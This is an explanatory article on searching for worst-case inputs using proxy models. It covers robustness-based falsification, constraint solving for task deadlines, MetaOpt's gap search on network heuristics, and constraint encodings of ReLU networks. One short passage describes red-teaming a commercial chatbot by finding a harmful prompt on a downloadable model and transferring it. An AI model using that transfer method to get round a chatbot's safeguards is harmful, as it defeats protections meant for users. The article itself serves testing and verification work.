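# Finding worst-case inputs for AI systems by searching over proxy models

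## Worst-case inputs, stress measures and proxy models

Worst-case testing is the search for the input on which a system performs worst. The system may be a program that assigns jobs to computers, a car's gearbox, a drone's autopilot or a chatbot. Engineers run these searches to find and fix failures before release. AI developers use the term "red-teaming" for the broader practice of deliberately searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that they can fix it. Much of the mathematics comes from the older field of testing cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery such as engines, aircraft or pacemakers.

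The real system is the one whose behaviour is in question, as its owners deploy and run it. X is the set of inputs that the tester allows. A stress measure f(x) is a number computed from a run on input x, and it rises as the system comes closer to failure or fails more badly. The worst-case input is the x in X with the largest f(x). For a job scheduler, x could be a list of jobs with their arrival times, and f(x) could be the longest time that any job waits.

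An input often describes how conditions change over time. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) tested a satellite model whose input is the temperature at four components over 24 hours. They defined each temperature curve by 16 values joined smoothly, so x was a list of 64 numbers, each within a fixed range. The satellite had to stay pointed within 2 degrees of its target.

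If X uses too few values per curve, it may leave out the shape that causes the failure. If it uses too many, it becomes too large to search well, as Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*. A worst case is therefore only the worst within the chosen X, and it may be so unlikely that no user will ever encounter it. For that reason, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, look for the most likely failure, which can be much milder than the worst.

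### Why ordinary testing misses the worst case

Ordinary testing samples inputs from typical use or at random, and measures the system's failure rate or average performance. It can run for a very long time without finding a failure that requires an unusual combination of circumstances. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure, 1,500 random tests have about a 1.5% chance of finding one.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a yearly contest between programs that look for failing inputs. One of the test models is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, whose inputs are throttle and brake, and one of its rules is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random testing made ten attempts to break this rule, each of up to 1,500 simulations, and never succeeded. CRLFal, which learns from each run which inputs to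 try next, broke it in all ten attempts, after about 31 simulations on average. Another tool, Part-X, estimated with 95% confidence that failing inputs fill no more than about 0.07% of the input space. GLLMPro, which asks OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, needed a single simulation each time. Its prompts kept the names of the signals, and a language model trained on text about cars probably needs little searching to suggest full throttle and no brake.

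A guided search still needs many runs, and each run on the real system may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Even a simulation can be too slow. Menghi and colleagues needed about 84 minutes to simulate one day of the satellite's operation, so a thousand runs in sequence would take 58 days. AI components add to the run time. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites neural-network controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as classic linear ones.

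The system may also be opaque. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) counts a system as a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a very large neural network is a black box even to the company that trained it and can read all its parameters. The tester can feed it inputs and observe outputs, but cannot work backwards from a failure to the input that would cause it.

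### Robustness and falsification

Some stress measures are physical quantities. For two aircraft, the natural measure is the miss distance, which is the gap between them at their closest approach. A smaller miss distance means greater stress. Other systems have requirements about what must hold over a period of time. Engineers write these as temporal rules, often in a formal language called signal temporal logic, and a program can calculate a number called robustness from such a rule.

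Shi and colleagues give a small example. The rule is that a quantity *a* stays below 1.0 for one second. A run produces two readings, 0.5 at the start and 1.2 at the end. The margin at each reading is the limit minus the value:

- 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5
- 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2

Because the rule must hold throughout the run, the run's robustness is the smaller margin, −0.2. The negative value means that the run broke the rule by 0.2. Robustness falls as the violation gets worse, so a tester who wants a stress measure reverses the sign, which gives f(x) = 0.2 here.

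Unlike a pass/fail verdict, a robustness score distinguishes between runs that pass. Runs with robustness 0.05 and 0.5 both obey the rule, but the first came much closer to breaking it, and a search program can then try inputs similar to the one that produced it.

Falsification is the search for an input with negative robustness. The usual method runs the system on a candidate input, computes the robustness, changes the input and repeats until the robustness drops below zero or the budget runs out. Deshmukh and colleagues formulate this as minimising robustness over all allowed inputs. A falsification tool normally stops at the first violation, however slight. A search for the worst case would continue, because a car that reaches 121 and a car that reaches 160 both break a limit of 120, but the second breaks it by much more.

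The choice of measure also steers the search, sometimes badly. Suppose a rule requires a car's speed to stay below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In a run that peaks at 110 and 4,700, the margins are 10 and 50. The robustness of the combined rule is the smaller margin, 10, which comes from the speed, even though the engine is within about 1% of its limit and the speed is about 8% below its limit. A search that tries to lower this number will push the speed up and may overlook the engine. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know the range of each, but Corso and colleagues point out that they may not know it in advance.

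### Proxy models

When the real system is too slow, expensive or opaque to search, the tester searches a proxy model instead. The proxy, which many papers call a surrogate, is simpler or cheaper to run and has its own stress measure, g(x), for the same inputs. The tester looks for an x that makes g(x) large and then tries that x on the real system. Proxies in this literature fall into four kinds, which overlap somewhat.

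A proxy model can be a set of equations or constraints. A scheduler, for example, can be described by statements such as "a job ends at its start time plus its running time" and "no two jobs occupy the same machine at once". An engineer can write these by hand from the design, and a program can then search for the list of jobs that produces the longest wait.

Another proxy model is an abstraction of a neural network, a simplified version that keeps the behaviour that matters to the test. Many networks consist largely of units that output 0 when their input z is negative and z itself when it is positive. The graph of this function is a bent line, and the bend makes exact calculation over millions of units hard. For z between −1 and 1, an abstraction can allow any output from the bent line up to the straight line (z + 1)/2. The allowed region is a triangle, which is much easier to calculate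 with but includes outputs the real unit can't produce. At z = 0, for example, the real unit outputs 0, whereas the abstraction allows anything from 0 to 0.5.

A learned or low-fidelity simulator imitates the system's behaviour without copying its workings. Fidelity means how closely the imitation matches the original. Menghi and colleagues fitted a fast model to a few recorded runs of a slow one, then searched the fast model for violations. They checked each violation on the slow model and refitted the fast model after every false alarm. On five public models, their tool, ARIsTEO, found 24% more violations in 31% less time than a standard tool that searched the original directly. On two versions of the satellite model, it found violations of all three requirements examined, in about four hours each, while the standard tool found none in four hours.

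The remaining kind of proxy is another AI model that stands in for the target. A tester who can reach a commercial chatbot only through its public interface may search for a harmful prompt on a different language model whose parameters anyone can download, then send the result to the chatbot. The method relies on the two models sharing weaknesses, even though the downloadable model was not built as a copy of the target.

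Some proxies, called over-approximations, never underestimate the real system's stress measure, meaning that g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in X. The maximum of g is then an upper bound on the maximum of f, because the real worst-case input scores at least as high on g as on f. The triangle gives an over-approximation if the stress measure is the unit's output and g takes the highest output that the triangle allows. A model fitted to data isn't necessarily an over-approximation. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) criticizes an earlier method on these grounds, because its guarantees covered the learned model but not the true system.

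Over-approximation can produce failures that the real system doesn't have. If an output above 0.4 counted as a failure, the triangle would include a failure at z = 0, where the real unit outputs 0. An input that is stressful on the proxy but not on the real system is a spurious worst case. Proxies with no guarantee also produce spurious worst cases, and they can miss real failures as well.

### Three separate questions

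A report that a tool "found the worst case" can mean that the search found the proxy's maximum, that the input it found is stressful on the real system, or that this input is the real system's maximum. An invented example with three inputs shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose that a score above 4 counts as a failure.

| Input | Proxy, g(x) | Real system, f(x) |
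|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 8 |

A perfect search of the proxy returns A, which is a spurious worst case. An imperfect search that stops at B misses the proxy's maximum but finds a genuine failure. The real worst case is C, which ranks last under the proxy, so a better search of the proxy would not return it.

Checking whether a search has found the proxy's maximum takes only mathematics and computing, but the tester has to run an input on the real system to learn whether it is stressful there. In the 2026 contest, for example, some failures reported by a tool called FalCAuN were not confirmed when the organisers re-ran the inputs. Khandait and colleagues attribute this partly to FalCAuN examining signals only at intervals and missing what happens in between. The contest's "original" systems are themselves simulations, however, so a confirmed failure of a simulated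 gearbox does not establish that a physical gearbox would also fail.

No single run can prove that an input is the worst one for the real system, since some untried input might be worse. Proving this requires a known relation between g and f across all of X, such as an over-approximation or a bound on the proxy's error. Suppose an over-approximation has a maximum of 9, and the input that reaches it scores 8.5 on the real system. The real maximum then lies between 8.5 and 9, and for most purposes the tester can stop.

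### Heuristic search and constraint solving

The search method determines how much a tester can say about the proxy's maximum. Heuristic search tries inputs, keeps the promising ones and varies them. Simulated annealing, a common form, makes a small random change to the current input and accepts it if the result is worse for the system. It occasionally accepts a change that makes the result better for the system, so that it doesn't stop at the first peak it reaches. Heuristic methods only require running the model and often find a good input quickly, but they cannot certify that it is the best. Deshmukh and colleagues describe surfaces with wide flat regions, where small changes make no difference, and narrow valleys that a search can easily step over. When a heuristic search finds nothing, the rule may hold or the search may have looked in the wrong places. No tool broke the rule for a model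 named SB2 in the 2025 and 2026 contests, but an input that breaks it may still exist.

A constraint solver takes a written description of the model and finds values that satisfy a set of logical or arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. For example, it can find an input with a stress measure above 9 or prove that the model has none. Some solvers can also maximise the stress measure directly. The description has to be in a form that the solver accepts, which rules out many real systems, such as the industrial models Menghi and colleagues mention that import arbitrary program code. Exhaustive methods also tend to fail as the model grows. Much of the appeal of a proxy is that the tester can make it simple enough to solve.

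FReaK, a tool that Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, works this way. It fits linear equations to recorded runs, uses a solver to compute the least robust behaviour that those equations allow, and runs the corresponding input on the original system. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in all ten attempts in the previous year's contest, FReaK found an input that broke the 120 speed rule, after about five simulations on average. ARIsTEO, which searches its fitted model heuristically, never found one in either year. The two tools also fit different types of model, so the solver may not explain all of the difference.

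A rule about the gap between the last two cars in a line of five was much harder for FReaK to break. It broke the rule in all ten attempts, but needed about 1,350 simulations on average when the contest fixed the form of the inputs. Most of those simulations tested an input that the solver had computed as the worst for the fitted equations, but the rule still held on the original model.

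## Writing the search for a worst case as a constraint problem

To use a constraint solver for a worst-case search, an engineer must write the proxy model as variables, constraints and an objective. The solver searches for values of the variables that satisfy the constraints and maximise the objective. Some of the variables describe the input, and the objective is the stress measure.

Stefano Di Alesio, Shiva Nejati, Lionel Briand and Arnaud Gotlieb applied this method to task deadlines in a series of papers from 2012 to 2015. The software that controls car engines, aircraft and fire alarms consists of many small tasks that share one or a few processors, and each task has to finish within a fixed time of its arrival. Some tasks arrive at regular intervals. Others arrive at unpredictable times, in response to outside events such as smoke reaching a sensor. A tester therefore wants to know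 which arrival times would make the tasks finish latest.

### An example with three tasks

Di Alesio, Briand and colleagues (2015), in *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Constraint Programming to Support Stress Testing*, give an example with three tasks on one processor. The operating system's scheduler always runs the available task with the highest priority. If a higher-priority task arrives, the scheduler suspends the current task and resumes it later.

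| Task | Duration | Deadline after arrival | Priority | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | Lowest | Time 0 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | Middle | When the first task finishes |
| Third | 2 | 3 | Highest | Chosen by the solver |

The first task is fixed at time 0, so the input is a single number, the arrival time of the third task. If the third task arrives at 1, it interrupts the first task, which finishes at 4 instead of 2. The second task then arrives at 4, runs without interruption until 7 and meets its deadline of 8. If the third task arrives at 3, the first task is done and the second has run for one unit. The third task interrupts the second for two units, so the second finishes at 7, one unit after its deadline of 6.

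Lateness is the finishing time minus the deadline, and it is negative for a task that finishes early. The second task's lateness depends on the third task's arrival as follows:

| Third task arrives at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second task arrives at | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second task finishes at | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Lateness of second task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

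A person can read the worst case off this table, but a solver needs the scheduler's behaviour as constraints on the times at which each task runs:

- No task runs before it arrives.
- The second task arrives at the moment the first one finishes.
- At most one task runs at a time.
- The scheduler suspends a task only while a task with higher priority is running.
- A task that is ready to run waits only if the processor is busy with a more important one.

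Because the solver maximises stress, it will exploit any unrealistic behaviour that the constraints allow. Without the last constraint, for example, it could make every task late by leaving the processor idle, which no real scheduler would do.

Di Alesio's group used the sum of 2 raised to the power of each task's lateness as the objective. When the third task arrives at 3, the three tasks have lateness −4, 1 and −1, so the score is 2⁻⁴ + 2¹ + 2⁻¹ = 2.5625. In a plain sum of lateness, early tasks would cancel out late ones. For example, one task that is 1 unit late and another that is 10 units early add up to −9, while two tasks that are each 1 unit early add up to −2. A solver maximising the plain sum would choose the second pair, even though both of its tasks meet their deadlines. With powers of 2, the first pair scores about 2 and the second scores 1, so the solver chooses the pair with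 the missed deadline. The formula can still rank a case with no missed deadlines too high, because five tasks that each finish 1 unit early score 2.5, while a single task that is 1 unit late scores 2.

Real systems have far too many combinations to list. By the group's count, an engine ignition system with only six tasks has about 2⁴⁴⁷ possible combinations of arrivals and schedules. Their solver therefore uses branch and bound. It splits the candidates into groups, calculates a ceiling on the score within each group and discards any group whose ceiling is below the best score found so far. Suppose it has found the score of 2.5625 in the example. If the third task arrives at 5 or later, the other two have already finished, so the score is 1.0625 whatever the exact time, and the solver can discard all those arrivals together. Once it has searched or discarded every group, the best input it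 has found has the highest score possible in the model.

### A true maximum that does no harm

The model needs a duration for each task, and engineers usually supply an estimate of the longest time it could take. Di Alesio, Nejati and colleagues warn in *Stress Testing of Task Deadlines* that if this estimate is too long, the solver can predict a missed deadline that will not occur on the real system.

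Suppose the second task really takes 2 units instead of 3. If the third task arrives at 3, the second finishes at 6, exactly on its deadline. This is borderline because the researchers' tallies count a lateness of zero as a miss. An arrival at 4 is a clearer case. It makes the second task 1 unit late in the model, but in the real system that task has finished by then, 2 units before its deadline. Arrivals at 2, 3 and 4 share the model's maximum, so the solver could return any of them. If it returns 4, it has solved the model correctly but found an input that is harmless in the real system. With the real duration, an arrival at 4 drops from the joint highest score on the full objective to the joint lowest, 0.8125.

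Overestimating durations can hide a real deadline miss at a particular arrival time, so a model that does this is not necessarily an over-approximation. In the same example, the second task might still take 3 units while the first really takes 1 unit instead of 2. If the third task arrives at time 1, the model predicts that the second will finish 1 unit early. In reality, the first task has already finished at time 1 and triggered the second, which has to wait for the third and finishes 1 unit late.

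### Genetic algorithms, constraint programming and a combination

Before this work, the leading method was a genetic algorithm, a heuristic search loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of arrival times, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters them to produce new ones. Constraint programming is the approach described above, in which an engineer writes the constraints and a general-purpose solver does the search.

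Di Alesio and colleagues compared the solver with the genetic algorithm on models of five systems, using published specifications and allowing one hour per run on a desktop computer. They ran the genetic algorithm 50 times on each system because its results vary, and the solver once because it always gives the same result. The table gives the total lateness of the worst schedule found, in the scheduler's time units, and the time taken to find it. Figures for the genetic algorithm are averages.

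| System | Tasks | Lateness, genetic | Lateness, solver | Minutes, genetic | Minutes, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine ignition | 6 | 13.2 | 19 | 15 | 40 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 12.1 | 13 | 25 | 18 |
| Small drone | 16 | 0.9 | 3 | 42 | 1 |
| Military aircraft | 23 | 19.2 | 34 | 40 | 23 |
| Satellite | 32 | 0.04 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

No run of the genetic algorithm beat the solver on any system. On the satellite, only 2 of its 50 runs found a missed deadline. The researchers think a search rule they gave the solver explains much of its lead on the larger systems. The rule makes the solver place high-priority tasks first, as the scheduler would, so it wastes less time on impossible schedules. On the two smallest systems, the genetic algorithm often matched the solver, and a few repeated runs would probably have found the same worst case.

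The 2015 paper combined the methods by first running the genetic algorithm to produce 100 good sets of arrival times. For each set, the solver then searches every variation in which arrival times move by no more than a few units, keeping fixed any task that cannot affect the latest one. In a small worked example, the genetic algorithm finds a schedule in which one task is 2 units late, and the solver doubles the delay to 4 by moving another task's arrival from 6 to 4. Each set of variations was small enough for the solver to prove that it had found the best one.

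In runs of about ten hours, the combination on average found its best results twice as fast as the solver alone and about 20% more slowly than the genetic algorithm. The solver alone needed between 3.5 and almost 10 hours. On the three smallest systems, the combination matched the solver's number of late tasks in at least three quarters of its 30 runs. On the military aircraft, it found a missed deadline in a third of its runs, while the genetic algorithm did so in only one run. The combination did not match the solver on the satellite. The researchers had revised the constraint model since the one-hour experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

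They also measured diversity, meaning how much one method's worst cases differ from each other in task timing, the pattern of interruptions and the number of times each task runs. On the ignition system the solver returned a single worst case, so its diversity was zero. The combination's worst cases there differed by an average of 83 time units in when tasks started and ended. On most measures the combination was about as diverse as the genetic algorithm.

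Diversity is especially useful when the model is only a proxy, because any one worst case may be spurious. A tester with 100 varied candidates has a better chance of finding at least one that causes a missed deadline on the real hardware. The size of this advantage is unknown because the experiments compared ways of searching the models and did not test the arrival times on the real systems.

The group also worked with Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian company whose software monitors offshore oil platforms for fires and gas leaks. In *Worst-case Scheduling of Software Tasks*, Di Alesio, Nejati and colleagues modelled five seconds of the software's operation with almost 600 variables and more than a million constraints. After three minutes, the solver found a schedule with a missed deadline. In the worst schedule it found in five hours, one task finished 10 milliseconds late three times. By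 changing only the objective, the researchers also found a response time of 1.2 seconds, against a limit of 1 second, and a processor load of 32%, against a limit of 20%.

### Measuring a system against the best possible result

A deadline gives the tester a fixed standard. For the many systems without one, the natural stress measure is how far the system falls short of the best possible result for the same input. Cloud companies, for example, route traffic and assign programs to servers with heuristics (quick, approximate algorithms) because computing the best answer would take too long. An operator may know that a heuristic does well on average without knowing how badly it can do.

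Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built a tool called MetaOpt to answer this question. When a higher result is better, its stress measure is

gap(x) = optimum(x) − heuristic(x).

Finding the largest gap is a bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains others. The outer problem is to choose the input x, and the inner problems are to calculate what the optimum and the heuristic would achieve for that x. Ordinary solvers do not accept this nested form, so MetaOpt rewrites the problem.

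Without the rewriting, the solver can report a gap that the heuristic never produces. Suppose a heuristic sends as much traffic f as it can over a network link with capacity 10, and customers want to send an amount d. The inner problem is to maximise f, subject to f ≤ d and f ≤ 10, and its answer is the smaller of d and 10. If an engineer copied only the two limits into the outer problem, the solver would set f to 0, because a poor result for the heuristic makes the gap larger. This is the same mistake as letting the solver leave the processor idle.

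MetaOpt replaces the instruction to maximise f with constraints that only the maximum satisfies. One way to do this uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard result about convex problems, which have no false peaks. For the link, the conditions add two numbers, a and b, one for each limit:

- f ≤ d and f ≤ 10
- a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b = 1
- a(d − f) = 0 and b(10 − f) = 0

Since a and b add up to 1, at least one of them is positive. If a is positive, f must equal d, and if b is positive, f must equal 10. In either case the traffic has reached a limit and cannot increase. The inner maximisation has become a list of constraints, which the solver can handle together with the rest of the problem.

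The optimum doesn't need this treatment, because a solver that maximises the gap already makes the optimum's result as large as possible. Heuristics that follow step-by-step rules don't need it either, because their rules, like the scheduler's, allow only one outcome for each input.

Constraints that multiply variables, such as a(d − f) = 0, slow the solver down, so MetaOpt offers another rewrite based on duality. Duality is the principle that a convex maximisation of this kind has a matching minimisation with the same answer. For the link, the matching problem is to minimise ad + 10b, with a and b as above. Requiring f = ad + 10b forces f to its maximum and leaves only one product, ad. MetaOpt removes that product by restricting d to a few preset values, such as 0, 5 and 10, and letting the solver pick one with yes-or-no variables. This works because the product of a yes-or-no variable and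 an ordinary one is easy to express with linear constraints.

Restricting inputs to preset values could exclude the worst input. On a 12-node network small enough for both rewrites, the gap found with preset values differed from the exact method's by 4% for one heuristic and matched it for another.

### Packing items into bins

Bin packing is a simplified version of assigning programs to servers. The aim is to fit items of various sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible, so the gap is now the number of bins the heuristic uses minus the optimal number. A common heuristic, first-fit, takes the items in order and puts each in the first bin with enough room.

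*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a small failure that MetaOpt found. Four items arrive in order, taking up 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. First-fit puts the first two together, which leaves 50% of the bin free, too little for a 51% item. Each 51% item then needs a bin of its own, for a total of three. The optimum is two, with 49% and 51% in one bin and 1% and 51% in the other. In a larger instance, first-fit uses 9 bins and the optimum is 8.

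A better-known variant sorts the items from largest to smallest first. Mathematicians took decades to prove its exact worst case, which is at most (11n + 6)/9 bins when the optimum is n. For an optimum of 6 bins, MetaOpt found an input that reaches the limit of 8, the same example that a mathematician had constructed by hand for the proof. When Namyar and colleagues restricted the inputs to at most 20 items whose sizes are multiples of 5% of a bin, the worst result MetaOpt found was 7 bins. That figure may be more relevant than the theoretical limit for an operator whose programs come in standard sizes.

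An operator who has found one bad input still doesn't know how many others there are or what causes the problem. Karimi's group proposed XPlain, a tool that starts from a bad input found by MetaOpt, samples nearby inputs, and expands the sampled region in directions where many samples are also bad. It fits a decision tree to describe the region's boundaries, then uses MetaOpt to find a bad input outside the region and repeats the process. For each region, it also runs thousands of samples and highlights the decisions that appear only in the heuristic's solution or only in the optimal one. On a small bin-packing problem, the resulting diagram shows that first-fit puts a large item in the first bin and therefore has to place the last item elsewhere.

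### Routing traffic on Microsoft's network

Microsoft routes traffic between its data centres with a heuristic called demand pinning. The heuristic sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the larger demands optimally using the remaining capacity. This makes the calculation much faster when most demands are small.

Namyar's group illustrates the danger with a five-node network. Customers want to send 100 units from node 1 to node 2, 100 from node 2 to node 3, and 50 from node 1 to node 3. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units. Demand pinning treats the 50-unit demand as small and sends it by the shortest path, through node 2. That leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units in total. The optimal routing sends the small demand along a longer path through nodes 4 and 5 and carries all 250 units.

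On a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the gap between demand pinning and the optimum was 33.9% of the network's total link capacity. For POP, a heuristic that splits the demands at random into groups and solves each group separately, the gap was 20.8%. Both gaps shrank by less than one percentage point when the search allowed only demands that resemble real traffic, with few pairs of nodes communicating and large demands only between nearby ones.

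Demand pinning did worst on inputs with many small demands between distant nodes, because each one used up capacity on a long chain of links. The researchers changed the heuristic so that it pins a small demand only if its path is short. With a limit of four links, the worst gap that MetaOpt could find was 12.5 times smaller. The researchers also tried running both demand pinning and POP and keeping the better result, because the two appear to fail on different inputs. MetaOpt still found inputs that were bad for both, and the gap improved by only 6%.

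Random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing are simpler methods that treat the heuristic as a black box. They tended to get stuck, and the gaps MetaOpt found were 1.7 to 17 times as large as the best of theirs. MetaOpt also has an advantage over the models of task deadlines because a heuristic is a short algorithm, which a model can reproduce exactly without relying on estimated durations. An engineer can then confirm a bad input by running the real code on it.

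### From small instances to large ones

Exhaustive search is often possible only for small inputs, but the worst small inputs may share a pattern that also holds for larger ones. The tools WISE and XSTRESSOR use this idea to find inputs that make a program run as long as possible.

Insertion sort sorts a list by moving each item left past every larger item. A tool can check all 24 possible orders of four items and find that reverse order is the slowest, with 6 moves, but no tool could check every order of 1,000 items. WISE examines every path that the program can take on small inputs and identifies which choices lead to the slowest one. On insertion sort's slowest path, the item being moved always has a larger item on its left, so it keeps moving until it reaches the front. On a longer list, WISE follows only those choices and uses a constraint solver to find a list that produces them. XSTRESSOR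 infers how the constraints grow with the length of the list, so it can write the constraints for a long list directly. For 1,000 items, these constraints describe a list in reverse order, which takes 499,500 moves.

The pattern may not hold at larger sizes. If a program uses insertion sort for lists of fewer than 16 items and another method for longer ones, we can learn little about its slowest long lists from its slowest short ones.

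Namyar and colleagues studied a version of bin packing in which each item has two sizes, such as the memory and processor time that a program needs. MetaOpt found inputs of 6, 9, 12 and 15 items, with optimums of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bins respectively, that made a common heuristic use twice as many bins as necessary. The researchers used this pattern to prove that such an input exists for every optimum of two or more bins. Earlier work had shown only that the ratio of the heuristic's bins to the optimum approaches 2 as the number of bins grows without limit.

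Where there is no proof, testers can check the pattern on a large instance. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, had a language model repair demand pinning using bad inputs from a medium-sized network. They then tested the repaired version, without further changes, on a network of 196 nodes. The worst gap their analysis tool found there was 27%, compared with 46% for the original. Much of the repair's benefit carried over to the larger network, but a large weakness remained.

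### Running time, unfinished searches and hand-written models

Constraint problems can become too large for a computer to handle. The Kongsberg model used up to 10 gigabytes of memory, and Di Alesio's group warns that the solver might not be able to load the model for much larger systems. On large networks, MetaOpt finds big gaps only if it divides the network into clusters. It first looks for bad demands within each cluster, then keeps those fixed and adds demands between pairs of clusters. Each step has a limit of 20 minutes.

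With such shortcuts, the search gives only a lower bound on the model's maximum. Some input does cause the 33.9% gap in the model, but another may cause a larger one. The Kongsberg runs also gave a lower bound, because they ended without proof that the solver had found the worst schedule.

Many solvers also keep an upper bound on the maximum score while they search. If a solver stops early with a best score of 8 and an upper bound of 12, the model's maximum is between 8 and 12. If the model is an over-approximation, the real system can't exceed 12 either. For a safety case, that upper bound may be more useful than the best input found.

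Someone also has to write the model. Kongsberg's engineers needed about 25 hours of work to collect the data for theirs, which the researchers considered worthwhile because the software has a long life and needs regular certification. Translating an algorithm into constraints takes expertise. First-fit is a one-sentence rule, but its model needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of item and bin, with constraints that make the variable "yes" only if the item fits in that bin and in no earlier one. Karimi and colleagues compare this to programming in assembly code, which is slow and error-prone. XPlain includes a language for describing a heuristic as a flow through a network, and a program that turns the description into constraints.

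Language models may take over some of this work. In the 2025 repair experiment, the language models tested could not produce usable mathematical models of heuristics without help, though newer ones may well do better. Other researchers have widened the range of systems that such tools can analyse. Sanjesh extends MetaOpt to systems that rely on learned predictors, and LENS needs no hand-written model.

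## Solving for the worst inputs of a neural network

A trained neural network is easier to translate into constraints than a scheduler, because it consists of known arithmetic operations. A program can turn each operation into constraints, and a solver can then search for the input that gives the highest output.

Many networks alternate between two kinds of step. First, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to get a sum z. Then it applies the bent-line function from the first section, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs 0 when z is negative and z otherwise. The weighted sum is already a linear constraint, so only the bend in ReLU needs special treatment.

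### Writing a ReLU unit as constraints

Suppose that z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, and that y is the unit's output. The translation adds a yes-or-no variable d, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, it forces y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 then means z cannot be negative. If d is 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ z then means z cannot be positive. The constraints therefore allow exactly the outputs the real unit produces.

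Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Each unit's z ranges from −1 to 1, so l is −1 and u is 1. If the first unit is on and the second is off, x1 must be at least x2, and the output is x1 − x2, which has a maximum of 1 at (1, 0). If the first is off and the second is on, the maximum is also 1, at (0, 1). If both units are on or both are off, x1 must equal x2 and the output is 0. The solver has covered every case, so the network's maximum is exactly 1.

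If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints describe the triangle from the first section, in which y can be as high as (z + 1)/2. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve because it has no yes-or-no variables. In the example, the upper limits for the two units are (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which add up to 1 for every input. The relaxed problem therefore gives the correct maximum but doesn't show which input produces it. Its highest possible output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), although the real output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.

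### Why the cost grows

Once the solver has fixed every d, the remaining problem is linear and quick to solve, but the number of combinations of d values doubles with each yes-or-no variable. Researchers often test their methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which could give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

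Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by using branch and bound, the method that Di Alesio's group used for task deadlines. Here, each group of candidates has certain units fixed as on or off, and the relaxed constraints for the other units give the group's ceiling. A unit needs no variable if its z cannot change sign. If x1 in the example were always at least 0.6 and x2 at most 0.4, the first unit would always be on and the second always off, so the network would have no bends. Problems with small input ranges are therefore much easier to solve than those with large ones.

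Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard it is to check whether they obey a rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ReluSplitter, which makes this check harder by rewriting a network so that more of its units can switch on or off. The rewriting doesn't change the network's outputs.

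No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The designer of one set of test networks in the competition translated logical formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, each with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). An allowed input can produce the target output only if some assignment of true and false makes the formula true, so a tool that checks the network also solves the logic problem.

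### Network sizes in the verification competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest between programs that check whether neural networks obey given rules. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a rule about the outputs and a time limit. The program must either prove that the rule holds throughout the range or produce a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. A tester can use such a program to find a network's maximum output by repeatedly checking whether the output can exceed a threshold. If the maximum lies between 0 and 8, the tester first tries 4, then 6 if the output can exceed 4 or 2 if it can't, and continues halving the interval.

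These are some of the networks in the 2026 contest:

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in one input |
|---|---|---|
| Stability check for a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

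Parameter counts alone can be a misleading guide to how hard these problems are. In some questions about VGG-16, only one pixel can vary, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. The contest also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but their inputs are only five numbers.

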